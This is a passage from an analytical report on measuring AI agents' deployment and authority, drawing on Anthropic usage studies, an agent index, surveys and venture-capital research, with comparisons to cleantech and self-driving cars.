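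Claude classified 73% of the calls as having a person involved in some way, and 80% as coming from agents with at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions or an approval step. About 8,000 actions in the sample, or 0.8%, appeared irreversible.

Anthropic treats the 73% as an upper bound. When its researchers checked Claude's answers, they found that Claude was nearly always right when it said no person was involved, but that it sometimes found involvement where there was none. For example, it could mistake an agent screening a customer's message for an agent working with that customer. A person can also be involved without approving the agent's individual steps, such as by giving it a task and then leaving.

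The data can also overstate agents' autonomy, because Anthropic can observe a call but not what its customer's software does next. If a shop's agent calls the refund tool and the shop's system holds the payment until a clerk confirms it, the call can look autonomous even though the agent has no authority to pay. The share of calls in which agents acted without approval could therefore be higher or lower than the 27% with no apparent human involvement.

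Anthropic sampled calls rather than agents, so the share of agents that sometimes take irreversible actions could be much larger than 0.8%. If a coding agent edits files 198 times while a shop's agent looks up one order and refunds it, only one call in 200 moves money, even though one of the two agents does. Software engineering made up nearly half of the sample, and agents doing that work make many small, easily reversed edits.

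The study also found less human involvement in more complex tasks. Claude found a person involved in 87% of calls on the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, and in 67% of calls on complex ones, such as writing a compiler. Anthropic suggests that approving every step becomes impractical when a task has hundreds of them. If that is right, companies will tend to approve a smaller share of steps as tasks get longer, even if they never decided to give up approval.

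### How approval changes with experience

Anthropic could follow whole sessions in Claude Code, its own coding agent. Claude Code asks the user to approve each action by default, but the user can switch to automatic approval. Users with fewer than 50 sessions of experience had all actions approved automatically in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% among users with 750 sessions.

Experienced users also interrupted the agent more, in around 9% of turns, compared with 5% for users with about 10 sessions. A turn is the work the agent does between the user's instruction and its next stop. Anthropic concludes that people move from approving each step to watching the work and intervening when something goes wrong, and it argues that this can be effective oversight. This still gives the agent authority, because it acts before anyone has approved the action. Watching works well for a draft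 of code, which a programmer can discard, but it would work less well for a refund agent, which may have sent the email by the time the clerk objects.

Part of the difference may arise because the people who kept using the product heavily were more willing to trust an agent from the start. The comparison covers people who signed up after September 19, 2025, so anyone who reached 750 sessions before the study appeared in mid-February had averaged about five a day.

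The longest stretches of uninterrupted work also grew. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the cutoff for the longest 0.1% of turns rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes, although the typical turn still lasted about 45 seconds. The rise did not jump when new models came out, and Anthropic infers that existing models could already do more on their own than users allowed. Longer turns became somewhat less common after mid-January, when the number of users was doubling and newcomers may have been more cautious.

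If users give agents more permission only gradually, over months of use, agents' authority will lag behind the models that make it possible. This is another reason a better model might attract funding before agents gain more authority.

The study also covers only one company's models, in late 2025 and early 2026. Claude did the classifying. Privacy rules prevented Anthropic's researchers from reading the customer data to check Claude's classifications, so they tested them on internal data where they could. The researchers could not separate real work from tests. Several of the riskiest groups of actions appeared to be security exercises, and some of the financial trades may have been simulations. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in showing that people remain in control of the agents it sells.

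### What 30 products allow

Product documentation covers more companies than Anthropic's data does. For their index, Staufer and colleagues read the public documentation of 30 agents and graded them on Feng and colleagues' five levels of autonomy. At level 1 the user directs the work, and at level 5 the user only observes. The grades describe products available at the end of 2025.

| Type of agent | Products | Typical level |
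|---|---|---|
| Chat assistants with tools | 12 | 1 to 3 |
| Browser agents | 5 | 4 to 5 |
| Business workflow agents | 13 | 1 to 2 during set-up, often 3 to 5 once running |

Products of the same type can have different approval rules. OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent, which can operate websites, asks for the user's approval before sensitive steps such as paying at a checkout. Comet, a browser with a built-in agent from the search company Perplexity, carries out a task without asking for such approval. Command-line coding agents usually ask before they edit a file or run a command.

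Business workflow agents come closest to the refund example. An employee chooses what will trigger the agent, such as a new email or a change in a database, and it may then run with nobody present. The software company HubSpot's version requires approval by default, but a customer can let it act automatically, so the agent's authority depends on the customer's settings. A grade of 5 describes what a product permits, and customers may use it at a lower level.

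Four of the 30 products run autonomously but have no documented way for a user to stop them. Staufer and colleagues did not test the products, so undocumented controls may exist. They gave each company four weeks to correct its entry, but only four companies replied with substantive comments.

The index also favours autonomous products because it includes only agents at level 2 or above, so its grades cannot show how common lower levels are among AI products. It leaves out agents built for a single field and systems that companies use only internally. A specialist customer-service agent with permission to pay refunds would not qualify, however much authority its customers gave it.

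### Six agent hours for every employee hour

*How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that by August, the company's interactive agents, which employees start and direct, were working six hours for every hour that employees worked. This is possible because one person can run many agents at the same time. Among research staff, the ratio was 19 to 1, according to *Anthropic 사내 고용 변화* (2026) ("Employment changes inside Anthropic"), a Korean summary of the study.

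The study's best-known figure, 6 to 1, leaves out agents that run entirely on their own. These agents matter most for authority because nobody directs them, which makes them the most likely to act without approval. With them included, agents' total hours had already passed employees' hours in March 2026, according to 华尔街见闻's *Anthropic发布内部就业报告* ("Anthropic publishes an internal employment report").

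Even the directed agents spent much of their time waiting for people, though accounts differ on how much. According to the Korean summary, agents in interactive sessions spent about 80% of the time waiting for human input. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’*, instead attributes 80% of delays to this waiting, which could be much less time. Hochstein (2026), in *Anthropic and the changing nature of work*, also interprets the study as showing that agents wait for people longer than they work, which is consistent with the Korean summary.

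The hours agents work are a poor measure of what they are allowed to do, but the study contains some indirect evidence that employees had stopped checking everything their agents produced. Reading all of it would take even non-technical staff half the working week. Employees responded by building tools to monitor the agents, and the share of work devoted to managing agents rose from 10% to 22%. Experienced Claude Code users similarly moved from approving their agents' actions to watching them.

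Few companies are like Anthropic, which makes the agents and has rebuilt its work around them. Wilmers and colleagues suggest that Anthropic could be a leading indicator for the rest of the economy, and it may be one for other software companies. Fortune (2026) reports that ClickUp, which makes project management software, had about 3,000 internal agents, or roughly three per employee. Some of those agents may hardly run, so the count can't be compared with a ratio of hours. ClickUp's chief executive described employees' new role as reviewing the work, which suggests that people there still check much of what the agents produce.

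### What firms report in surveys

Agents appear much more widespread in surveys than in usage records. In a McKinsey survey of 1,993 companies in June and July 2025, cited by Staufer and colleagues, 62% of respondents said their organisations were at least experimenting with agents. In Anthropic's *The 2026 State of AI Agents Report*, a survey of over 500 technical leaders in late 2025, 80% reported measurable economic returns from their investments in agents.

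Workers describe smaller effects on their organisations. In a survey by Glean, 87% of digital workers used AI at work, but only 13% said their organisation was performing significantly better because of it. The workers spent an average of 6.4 hours a week supplying AI tools with missing context, checking their output and correcting their mistakes. Like Anthropic, Glean sells AI products to businesses, so both companies gain from persuading managers that the technology is spreading.

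The US Census Bureau's Business Trends and Outlook Survey covers firms of all sizes across the country, but its main question about AI is whether a business uses AI of any kind. A bakery that writes advertisements with a chatbot and a wholesaler whose agent pays suppliers would both answer yes, so the result is a poor measure of agent use and does not measure how much authority agents have.

In June 2025, Gartner predicted that companies would cancel more than 40% of their agentic AI projects by the end of 2027 because of rising costs, unclear value or weak controls on risk. This is one firm's forecast, not a count of cancellations, and the deadline is still a year away. The forecast is compatible with McKinsey's 62%, which would include companies that were experimenting with agents when surveyed but abandoned them later. A cancelled project also does not always mean less use of agents, since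 the company might have replaced its own system with one it bought.

Surveys and usage logs disagree mainly because surveys count the firms that use agents, while logs count how much the agents are used. Suppose that 62 out of 100 firms try an agent. Sixty of them run pilots that make 100 calls a month each, and the other two, both software companies, make a million each. A survey would show that 62% of firms use agents, and a log would show that two firms account for over 99% of the calls. Both results would be correct, but an investor could cite the first to argue that agents are everywhere, and a sceptic could cite the second to argue that they are barely used outside the software industry.

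Survey respondents also decide for themselves what counts as an agent. When vendors rename chatbots as agents, their customers can truthfully report having bought an agent. The senior staff who answer may know that a project exists but not whether anyone relies on it. Logs avoid these problems, but each records only what happens within one company's service.

Stein cites a survey by Pan and colleagues that came closer to measuring authority. It covered 306 people working on agents, and 68% of those deploying them kept them under tight limits, typically allowing no more than ten steps before a person intervened. An agent could issue a refund within ten steps, so this kind of limit does not show whether a person approves consequential actions.

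Interviews help explain why companies have so far tried AI agents more widely than they have given them authority. Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026) draws on 66 interviews at 58 companies that use Claude. The most valuable uses often required the companies to reorganise jobs and workplaces around AI, which is likely to take longer than trying out an agent.

### How far the shift to operating has spread

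These sources support a shift from generating to operating in software work, but they are much weaker evidence of that shift across the economy. Software and other IT tasks account for 67% of the tools Stein found and 90% of server downloads. In Stein's breakdown by occupation, computer and mathematical jobs account for 92% of tool downloads but employ only 1.8% of the world's workers.

Programmers are more likely than other workers to install tools from a package library, so downloads exaggerate software's share, though the effect seems modest. IT tools still make up about 80% of Smithery's count of uses, which includes servers that people reach over the internet. In Anthropic's sample of calls, software made up nearly half, and no other field accounted for more than a few percent.

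Data from OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers buy access to many companies' models, suggest that even developers still used AI mainly to generate content. Stein cites a study that found that by late 2025 tool calling had risen to about 15% of all tokens, the fragments of text that models process. Tokens are an imperfect measure, because a long essay uses thousands of them and a command to pay $60 uses very few. But the result covers many model makers, unlike Anthropic's data.

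Much of what agents do to outside systems also involves little authority. A coding agent that edits a file on its user's computer changes an outside system, so Stein's method counts the editing tool as an action tool. But the edit affects other people only if the code goes into a product they use, and a colleague may review it first. The 65% share of action tools doesn't measure how often such reviews happen.

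These measurements end by February 2026. Agent hours at Anthropic passed employee hours in March 2026, so the economy-wide figures probably understate how much agents do now. No later public dataset shows whether the growth since then has spread beyond software or whether companies have relaxed their approval rules.

### Which parts of authority the measures cover

None of these measures covers all four parts of an agent's authority well.

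| Measure | Access | Approval | Reversibility | Cost of an error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stein's MCP tools | Monthly data on public tools | None | None | Rough guide from occupations |
| Anthropic's sample of calls | Some data on restricted permissions | One estimate of human involvement | One estimate | Claude's risk scores from 1 to 10 |
| Anthropic's Claude Code sessions | None | Automatic approval and interruptions, for one product | None | None |
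| Staufer and colleagues' index | What each product can reach | What each product's rules allow | None | None |
| Wilmers and colleagues' agent hours | None | None | None | None |
| McKinsey and Census Bureau surveys | None | None | None | None |

A public monthly series exists only for access, and it records the tools available to agents but not which accounts companies have connected them to. Nobody regularly publishes the share of agents' actions that go ahead without prior approval, the share that cannot be undone, or the losses that agents' mistakes cause. Anthropic's estimates of approval and reversibility cover one provider at one time. The AI Agent Index has appeared twice, but Staufer and colleagues substantially changed its inclusion criteria for the second edition, so comparing the two would not show a reliable trend.

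Some companies could produce better figures from records they already keep. For example, a payments firm could count the refunds that agents issued without a clerk's approval and how many of those the shop later had to correct. Similarly, Stein proposes that financial regulators track agents' share of all transactions. Until someone publishes such figures for a series of years, forecasters cannot compare agents' authority with their funding year by year and have to rely on the dates when particular systems began to act without approval.

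## What research on earlier technologies says about venture money as a forecast

Economists have decades of data on venture money and earlier technologies, but the agent boom is only about three years old. In most studies that test which comes first, venture money follows signs of progress, such as patents and customers' orders, more clearly than it precedes them. Startups that raise money in a boom fail more often than others, and some technologies spread widely only after their early investors lost money.

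This research is only indirect evidence about agents. Few of the studies measure deployment and none measures authority, so they use proxies such as patents, hiring and startup outcomes.

### Whether funding improves a forecast

Suppose that agents at a chain of shops issued 1,000 refunds last quarter and 1,200 this quarter. A forecaster who knows nothing about investors can guess that they will issue about 1,400 next quarter. Funding figures are useful only if they improve on that guess. The standard test, which the economist Clive Granger published in 1969, uses a regression like this one:

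Dₜ = a + b₁Dₜ₋₁ + … + bₘDₜ₋ₘ + c₁Fₜ₋₁ + … + cₘFₜ₋ₘ + eₜ

Dₜ is deployment in quarter t, such as the number of refunds that agents issued without approval, and F is venture funding for agents. The equation uses m past quarters. The b coefficients measure how well past deployment predicts present deployment, and the c coefficients measure what past funding adds. The constant a sets the starting level, and eₜ is the remaining error. By this test, funding predicts deployment if the equation fits significantly better with the c terms than without them. Swapping D and F tests whether deployment predicts funding.

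A positive result, which economists call "Granger causality", shows only that one series helps predict another. Because a better AI model can raise both funding and deployment, a fuller test would also include a measure of model quality.

Agent funding has grown quickly for only about a dozen quarters, which is too few for the test. With m = 4, the first four quarters supply only past values, leaving eight to explain. The equation has nine coefficients, so it can fit any eight numbers perfectly, whether or not funding predicts deployment. With m = 1, there are eleven quarters to explain and three coefficients. Funding would then have to account for about 40% of the variation in deployment that past deployment doesn't explain to pass the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance.

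The version with m = 1 also looks back only three months, while a seed round may take years to lead to a product that customers use. In self-driving cars, for example, the funding boom came years before driverless service. If agents take three years to go from funding to deployment, twelve quarters of data include no quarter of deployment that a forecaster can match with funding from three years earlier.

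Both series have also risen steeply, and two rising series can seem related when they are not. Analysts usually study changes instead of levels to avoid this problem, but doing so loses another quarter's data.

### AI hiring in Europe

The study closest to the question, *Do AI Activity Indices Really Measure AI Activity?*, uses data from 2018 to 2025 to compare AI venture funding in European countries with an index of AI hiring one year later. The index, from the OECD and LinkedIn, measures how much faster the hiring of people with AI skills grew than hiring in general.

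In one specification, more funding is associated with a higher index the next year (coefficient 3.60, standard error 1.73), a result that just passes the 5% significance threshold. Funding enters as a logarithm, so doubling it is associated with an index about 2.5 points higher. That is modest compared with the rise in the median country's index from −4.9 in 2022 to 8.0 in 2025.

This specification includes country and year effects. Country effects remove lasting differences, such as Britain's larger technology sector, and year effects remove shocks that hit every country at once. The regression tests whether a country whose funding is unusually high for that country and year later has unusually high AI hiring. Without these effects the coefficient is −0.22, which is indistinguishable from zero. A regression by industry, with employment growth as the outcome, also shows no relationship.

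The version without the effects is closer to a forecaster's situation, because nobody knows next year's common shock in advance. The positive result might help predict which countries will have more AI hiring than others, but it would not predict whether AI hiring will rise.

The data are also fragile. British investors in IT infrastructure supplied about 54% of the European funding total in 2025. In at least 81 of 208 cases, the hiring index was positive in one download and negative in another made at a different time.

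The study also derives the smallest effect that a regression of this kind can reliably detect:

Smallest detectable effect = (t₀.₉₇₅ + t₀.₈) × σ

Here σ is the standard error. The two t values come from a standard statistical table and are chosen so that the regression has an 80% chance of detecting a real effect of that size. They grow as the effective number of countries falls, and that number can be much smaller than the actual number if a few countries supply most of the variation. In the study's main regression, on employment, the 24 countries carried about as much information as two to six would.

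If about 25 countries counted equally in the funding regression, the formula would give 1.73 × 2.9, or about 5, which is larger than the reported 3.60. A study that usually misses effects of a given size tends to overestimate the ones it finds, because only unusually high estimates pass the significance threshold. So the true relationship, if there is one, is probably weaker than 3.60.

### Investors who follow customers and patents

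Kaminski, Hopp and Tykvova (2018), in *New Technology Assessment in Entrepreneurial Financing*, used Granger's test to compare monthly venture investment in American startups with the money raised on Kickstarter, a website where people pay in advance for products that do not exist yet. Their data covered 54,943 Kickstarter projects and 3,313 venture deals over the 39 months from April 2012 to June 2015.

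Past crowdfunding improved the forecast of venture investment (p = 0.023), but past venture investment did not improve the forecast of crowdfunding (p = 0.91). A p-value is the chance of seeing a result at least this strong if there were no relationship. The link between crowdfunding and venture investment was strong for hardware and absent for media and fashion.

The smart lock market shows how investors may follow customers. A startup called Lockitron raised about $2 million directly from people who wanted its lock. Venture investors saw that demand and put a similar sum into a rival, August, which entered the market a few months later.

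The result depends on how many past months the regression includes. The p-value is 0.023 with five months, but 0.11 with four and 0.13 with six. Kaminski and colleagues see the similar rise on either side as a sign of robustness, but a researcher who had chosen four or six months would have reported no significant effect. The published paper, *New technology assessment in entrepreneurial financing* (Kaminski, Hopp and Tykvova, 2019), extends the data to 2017 and again finds that crowdfunding came first, this time in fashion as well.

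The 2018 analysis left out software companies, so it provides little direct evidence about startups like those that build agents. If investors in agents also follow customer demand, a forecaster who can observe that demand gains little from watching the investors. But trial use of agents is often private, whereas Kickstarter publishes its pledge totals, so forecasters could learn more from funding for agents than they could from funding for smart locks.

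Patents, which are also public, seem to attract venture money too. Lahr and Mina's *Coaching or Selection?* (2012) studied 940 small and medium-sized firms in Britain and the United States that had recently sought finance. Of the 94 that had received money from venture funds or individual investors, 44.8% were applying for patents, compared with 12.3% of the rest.

The gap in patenting between venture-backed firms and the others already existed when the investors put in their money, and it did not widen afterwards. In the following period, 11 venture-backed firms started applying for patents and 11 stopped, while 52 of the other firms started and 26 stopped.

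Lahr and Mina then jointly estimated how patents affect a firm's chance of getting venture money and how that money affects later patenting. When they estimated the effect of venture money alone, it seemed to increase patenting. In the joint model, the effect became insignificant or negative in most versions. The final paper, *Venture capital investments and the technological performance of portfolio firms*, reached the same conclusion. Cambridge Judge Business School, where both researchers worked, explained that investors may prefer a firm to sell one or two promising inventions than to keep producing new ones.

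Funding can be a useful forecast if investors choose companies well, but a forecaster who already has the patent records learns from the funding only what investors knew that the records don't show.

Some older research suggests that venture money comes before innovation. Kortum and Lerner (2000), in *Assessing the Contribution of Venture Capital to Innovation*, studied twenty American industries over three decades and found that increases in venture capital were associated with significantly more patents. Between 1983 and 1992, venture capital equalled less than 3% of corporate research and development spending but may have accounted for 8% of industrial innovations.

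Kortum and Lerner also tested whether investors were simply chasing inventions. A 1979 change in American policy made it easier for pension funds to invest in venture capital, so funding rose for a reason that had little to do with new technology. Patenting still increased with the funding. This is the best evidence here that venture capital causes invention, though the size of the effect is uncertain. *Does Venture Capital Spur Innovation?*, a 1998 working version of their paper, put venture capital's share of innovations at about 15%, nearly twice the later figure.

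An invention can also earn a patent without anyone using it. Hirukawa and Ueda, in *Venture Capital and Industrial Innovation*, found that the link between venture capital and patents grew stronger in the late 1990s but that venture capital had no effect on productivity growth. Productivity is a closer measure of deployment than patents are, since a new machine or program makes an industry more efficient only if firms use it.

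Lahr and Mina describe another study by the same two economists that comes close to Granger's test. It found little evidence that venture investment preceded a rise in an industry's patents, but faster productivity growth did seem to precede venture investment. Popov and Roosenboom (2013) call the two explanations "venture capital first" and "innovation first". An earlier version of their European study found a positive link between venture investment and patents, though weaker than in the United States.

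### What investors fund in a boom

A venture boom changes which startups get money as well as how many. Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf (2013), in *Investment cycles and startup innovation*, followed 12,285 American startups that raised their first venture money between 1985 and 2004. For each startup, they counted how many others raised their first round in the same quarter and tracked its outcome through 2010.

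A startup funded in a quiet quarter (the 25th percentile of activity) had a 20% chance of going bankrupt, compared with 35% for one funded in a busy quarter (the 75th percentile). Among the startups that eventually went public, those funded in busy quarters were worth $54 million more on the day they listed. They also had more patents, and other inventors cited those patents more often.

Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf conclude that investors take bigger risks in a boom. The successful startups from busy quarters were not worth less, which they should have been if investors had merely become careless. Rhodes-Kropf told MIT Sloan that every project that would have been funded anyway still gets money, and more radical projects do too. The pattern held when the researchers compared investments by the same firm at different times, and it was clearest among experienced investors.

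Part of the pattern seems to come from the supply of money. Pension funds and university endowments often set aside one sum for both venture funds and buyout funds, which buy established companies. Venture investment can therefore be partly predicted from the money buyout funds raised one to two years earlier, even though buyout fundraising should have little to do with new technology. When Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf used only the part of venture activity predicted by buyout fundraising, the link with risk became stronger.

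A funding boom can therefore start without any technical advance, simply because investors have more money to place, but it still tends to produce more surviving companies. The study's estimates imply that a busy quarter has two to three times as many first rounds as a quiet one. If 100 startups raise money in a quiet quarter and 250 in a busy one, about 80 of the first group and 160 of the second avoid bankruptcy. A forecaster could reasonably expect more agent companies from a boom year to survive, while having less confidence in any particular one.

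### Cleantech: the technology spread but investors lost money

Venture investors put more than $25 billion into clean-energy startups between 2006 and 2011 and lost over half of it, according to a 2016 study by Gaddy, Sivaram and O'Sullivan at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. The world's solar capacity then grew from about 70 gigawatts at the end of 2011 to more than 1,800 at the end of 2024.

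Solyndra, a Californian startup, shows how investors could be right about solar power and still lose money. It made panels from glass tubes with a thin, silicon-free coating, at a time when silicon was expensive. Private investors put in about $1 billion, and the US government guaranteed a loan of $535 million. The price of silicon then collapsed, and Chinese manufacturers rapidly expanded production of ordinary silicon panels. Solyndra filed for bankruptcy in 2011.

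The boom correctly predicted the spread of solar power about a decade ahead, but it mostly failed to predict success for the funded firms. There were exceptions, as the research on booms would suggest. Tesla raised venture money in the same years and became one of the world's most valuable companies. Much of solar power's later growth came from government subsidies and cheap mass production, so the venture money may have contributed little to it.

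An agent startup doesn't need a factory, so it can change its product more cheaply than Solyndra could. But it could still lose its customers to large technology companies, much as Solyndra lost out to Chinese manufacturers.

Most firms that use a new technology do not raise venture money. *Technifying Ventures* (Ando, Dinlersoz and colleagues, 2025) uses US Census data and finds that a small group of firms receives venture backing, while a much broader range adopts advanced technology. Venture data therefore exclude most of the firms whose decisions determine how far a technology spreads.

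Those firms may also have good reasons to wait. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (Tewari, 2026) models a company that can install an AI system now, run a pilot, or wait a year and see how much AI improves. Installing now brings immediate benefits, but the installed system gains only a fraction, ρ, of later improvements. Suppose ρ is 0.3 and the company expects to install next year if it waits. Ignoring what it would learn from using the system, each extra unit of expected progress then adds 1 to the value of waiting and only 0.3 to the value of installing now.

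Faster progress can therefore make a company delay full deployment, even though it makes AI more valuable. If the same progress also excites investors, funding will rise while deployment slows, and the lead time between the two will lengthen. Tewari, who works at a venture firm, offers no data on how often this happens, but the model shows why a lead time measured in one period might not hold in the next.

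### Scoring funding as a signal

The simplest way to test a signal is to count how often it appeared before successes and before failures. A software developer who had helped write the XML data standard did something close to this in a January 2004 blog post. The developer took seven technologies that had succeeded and seven that had failed, and scored each from 0 to 10 for how eagerly investors had backed it, allowing for how much money was available at the time.

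The winners' average score was 5.7 and the losers' was 5.9. Treating a score of 7 or more as heavy investment gives this result:

| Investment score | Winners | Losers |
|---|---|---|
| 7 or more | 4: SQL databases, PC software, the web, Java | 5: object databases, "fourth-generation" programming languages, AI, VRML (3D web pages), interactive television |
| Below 7 | 3: Unix and the C language, open source, XML | 2: the Ada language, SGML (a forerunner of XML) |

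The top row has four hits and five false alarms, and the three winners in the bottom row are misses. Ada and SGML attracted no investment and lost, so low funding correctly predicted their results.

A likelihood ratio summarises how much such a signal should change a forecaster's mind. It divides the share of winners that had the signal by the share of losers that had it:

(4 ÷ 7) ÷ (5 ÷ 7) = 0.8

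The forecaster multiplies the odds of success by this ratio, which is 0.8 here. After heavy investment, an estimate of 50% would fall to 44%. With a ratio of 5, it would rise to 83%. A ratio of 1 would mean that investment gave no information about success, and 0.8 is close to that.

The table is weak evidence. One person chose the technologies and scored them from general knowledge, already knowing which had succeeded. With only fourteen technologies, the data are compatible with any ratio from about 0.4 to 1.8, so investment could have been a moderately useful signal or a misleading one.

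The result also depends on when one counts the winners. The table lists AI as a loser with the maximum score of 10, which was a fair judgement in 2004. Moving it to the winners raises the likelihood ratio to 0.94, and the winners now have the higher average score, 6.3 against 5.2 for the losers. An investor who backed AI companies in the 1980s would have been right about the technology but several decades early.

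### What share prices add

Venture data cover the startups that sell agents, but many of the companies that might use them are publicly traded. *The Rise of Agents and the Labor Market* (Borri, Cheremukhin and colleagues, 2026) uses share prices to estimate how much agents matter to each of 1,784 listed American companies.

OpenRouter handles about 2% of the world's AI use. In its usage data, responses that ended with the model calling an outside tool accounted for between 8% and 9% of tokens from June to September 2025 and 77% in September 2026. This is a useful monthly record of agent use, but it covers only 21 months and counts a call that reads a file the same as one that sends a payment.

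The timing suggests that models mattered more than investment. The share hardly moved in the summer of 2025, although investors were already putting large sums into agent startups. It then rose every month after September 29, when Anthropic released Claude Code 2.0 and a new model, Claude Sonnet 4.5. Earlier funding may also have contributed after a delay, and we can't separate the two effects from a single turning point.

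Borri and colleagues next measured whether each company's shares tended to rise, relative to the market, in weeks when agent use grew unusually fast. They call the result the company's agentic beta. A high beta suggests that investors expect the company to gain from agents, and a negative one that they expect it to lose. The researchers estimated a similar beta for AI use in general.

Companies with higher agentic betas in September 2025 later increased their capital spending faster. One standard deviation more exposure was associated with about 6% more growth over the next three financial quarters, compared with a year earlier. But when the regression also included exposure to AI in general, the coefficient on agents fell from 5.95 to 0.81, which is indistinguishable from zero, while the coefficient on general AI exposure was 9.15. Neither measure predicted research and development spending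 once the regression controlled for industry and company characteristics.

Exposure to agents does not clearly improve a forecast of company investment once general AI exposure is known. This is only weak evidence against a link with deployment, because businesses often pay for agents through subscriptions or usage fees, which do not count as capital spending. For example, a shop could let an agent handle all its refunds without buying any equipment.

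Agentic betas were better at predicting what companies said about AI. Companies with betas one standard deviation higher were 1.4 percentage points more likely to mention agents in their official filings over the next six months (the average was 5.5%). They were also 2.1 points more likely to include a sentence about using or deploying AI (the average was 27%). Both results held after the researchers controlled for general AI exposure. Growth in job postings was about 2% lower over six months at companies with higher agentic betas.

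Share prices seem to carry information that venture data lack, because they cover potential users of agents and change every day. But the regressions explain less than 1% of the variation in which companies mention agents, so a beta is little guide to any one company. No study has yet put venture funding and agentic betas in the same forecast to see which adds more.

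## Self-driving cars: a funding boom years before driverless service

A driverless taxi has far more authority than an agent that issues refunds. Nobody approves its decisions to turn, brake or pull over, and a bad decision can kill someone. Investors began putting large sums into self-driving startups around 2016. Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, opened a driverless service to the public in part of Phoenix in October 2020, but the service stayed small until 2024.

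### Funding from 2015 to 2026

Most counts of self-driving funding cover only a few years, so the table combines two. *Mobility Tech VC Trends* (Geurkink, 2025) gives PitchBook's worldwide totals for mobility technology, which includes electric cars, scooters, delivery and ride-hailing as well as self-driving. The venture firm F-Prime counts only self-driving companies, using PitchBook's data for North America, Europe and Israel. Its figures for 2020 to 2024 come from its *State of Robotics* (2025), and the later figures come from the 2026 edition.

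| Year | Mobility technology, worldwide | Self-driving companies, three regions |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 | $25.6 billion | – |
| 2016 | $38.3 billion | – |
| 2017 | $35.3 billion | – |
| 2018 | $58.7 billion | – |
| 2019 | $60.9 billion | – |
| 2020 | $50.9 billion | $8.2 billion |
| 2021 | $94.0 billion | $9.7 billion |
| 2022 | $42.6 billion | $4.1 billion |
| 2023 | $26.5 billion | $2.4 billion |
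| 2024 | $27.2 billion | $8.4 billion |
| 2025 | – | $0.9 billion or $1.3 billion |
| 2026, to March | – | $16 billion (Waymo alone) |

The best evidence on funding for self-driving companies before 2020 is their share of AI investment. They received less than 5% of investment in AI startups until 2015, 23% in 2017 and 30% in mid-2018, according to MLex's *AI investment increasingly going to self-driving vehicle startups, OECD report says* (2019). Brookings' *Gauging investment in self-driving cars* suggested at the time that 2016 might have been a tipping point.

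Self-driving funding first peaked in 2021 and was 75% lower two years later. Crunchbase's total for 2021, in an article reposted by CryptoRank, is $12.7 billion, which is higher than F-Prime's.

Waymo accounted for most of the recovery, raising $5.6 billion in October 2024, two thirds of F-Prime's total for that year. Without Waymo's rounds, F-Prime's totals would be $7.2 billion for 2021, $2.4 billion for 2023 and $2.8 billion for 2024. PitchBook's worldwide figures show a stronger recovery among companies other than Waymo, from about $2.8 billion in 2023 to $5.2 billion in 2024.

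Funding then dropped to about $1 billion in 2025, which F-Prime attributes to companies working through money they had already raised. In February 2026 Waymo raised $16 billion at a valuation of $126 billion, the largest round in the industry's history. Vidal and Gupta (2026), writing for S&P Global, counted $23.3 billion raised across the industry in 2026 by late April, more than in any full year since at least 2017. Their count also includes parts suppliers and a maker of unmanned boats, and it puts 2025 funding at $10.2 billion, roughly ten times F-Prime's figure.

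Totals for longer periods differ for the same reason. S&P Global counts nearly $37 billion in funding for self-driving startups from 2009 to 2024, while the OECD counts $147.4 billion for AI companies in mobility and autonomous vehicles from 2012 to 2022.

PitchBook has also revised some of its past funding figures. *Mobility Tech* (Hussain, 2021) showed mobility funding falling by 35% in 2019, from $68.1 billion to $44.3 billion. PitchBook's current figures show a slight rise that year. New category definitions may explain some of the change, but a forecaster who read the 2021 report would have seen a slump that is absent from the current data.

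### Rides, cities and cars

Waymo's own announcements supply most of the figures on driverless rides in the United States.

| Date | Waymo rides per week | Metropolitan areas | Cars |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2020 | Not published | 1 | Not published |
| May 2023 | 10,000 | 2 | Not published |
| May 2024 | 50,000 | 3 | Not published |
| October 2024 | 150,000 | 3 | About 700 |
| April 2025 | 250,000 | 4 | About 1,500 |
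| February 2026 | 400,000 | 6 | Not published |
| September 2026 | About 600,000 (estimate) | 13 | At least 3,600 |

The last row needs explanation. In *4 Million Trips Per Month*, Herger (2026) counts 13 metropolitan areas with a commercial Waymo service after openings in Tampa, San Diego and Denver on September 1. Waymo does not publish its fleet size by city, but the German version of Herger's post, *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat*, lists Bloomberg's estimates, including more than 1,200 cars in San Francisco, 900 in Los Angeles and 500 in Phoenix. The ten largest fleets add up to at least 3,600 cars.

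California requires companies to report their rides. Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, calculates from the state's data that Waymo gave about 357,000 driverless rides a week there in September, 50% more than a year earlier. San Francisco and Los Angeles have about 58% of Waymo's cars, based on Bloomberg's estimates. If cars elsewhere are equally busy, the national total is about 600,000 rides a week. Herger's headline figure of 4 million trips a month, which he poses as a question, equals over 900,000 a week and looks too high.

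Rides are a better measure of deployment than cars or miles. Between the second and third quarters of 2026, Waymo's mileage in California rose by 18% while its rides fell by 3%, and the cars had no passenger for nearly 48% of the miles they drove. Waymo continued to expand in October, adding nearly 250 square miles of coverage across five areas, according to *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities* (Lambert, 2026).

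Waymo's cars sometimes stop for remote assistance. Hubbard reports about 162,000 such stops in California in the third quarter, or roughly four per hundred rides. Remote staff advise the car when its software can't confidently choose an action, but the car still does the driving. The great majority of rides involve no request for help, so the cars meet the test for real authority.

No other American company is close to Waymo in deployment. Tesla opened a service in Austin in June 2025 with an employee in the passenger seat, and Amazon's Zoox began offering free rides to the public in Las Vegas that September. F-Prime calls Waymo the only provider in the West with meaningful deployments.

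Waymo's main rival is Apollo Go, a service run by the Chinese search company Baidu. In October 2025, Baidu reported 250,000 fully driverless rides a week, about the rate Waymo had reached in April. Pony.ai, a venture-backed startup, had nearly a thousand driverless taxis by late 2025 and runs them in China's four largest cities. Driverless taxis operate commercially in more than 20 cities worldwide, according to the IEA's *Autonomous vehicles* (2026).

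### How California granted authority

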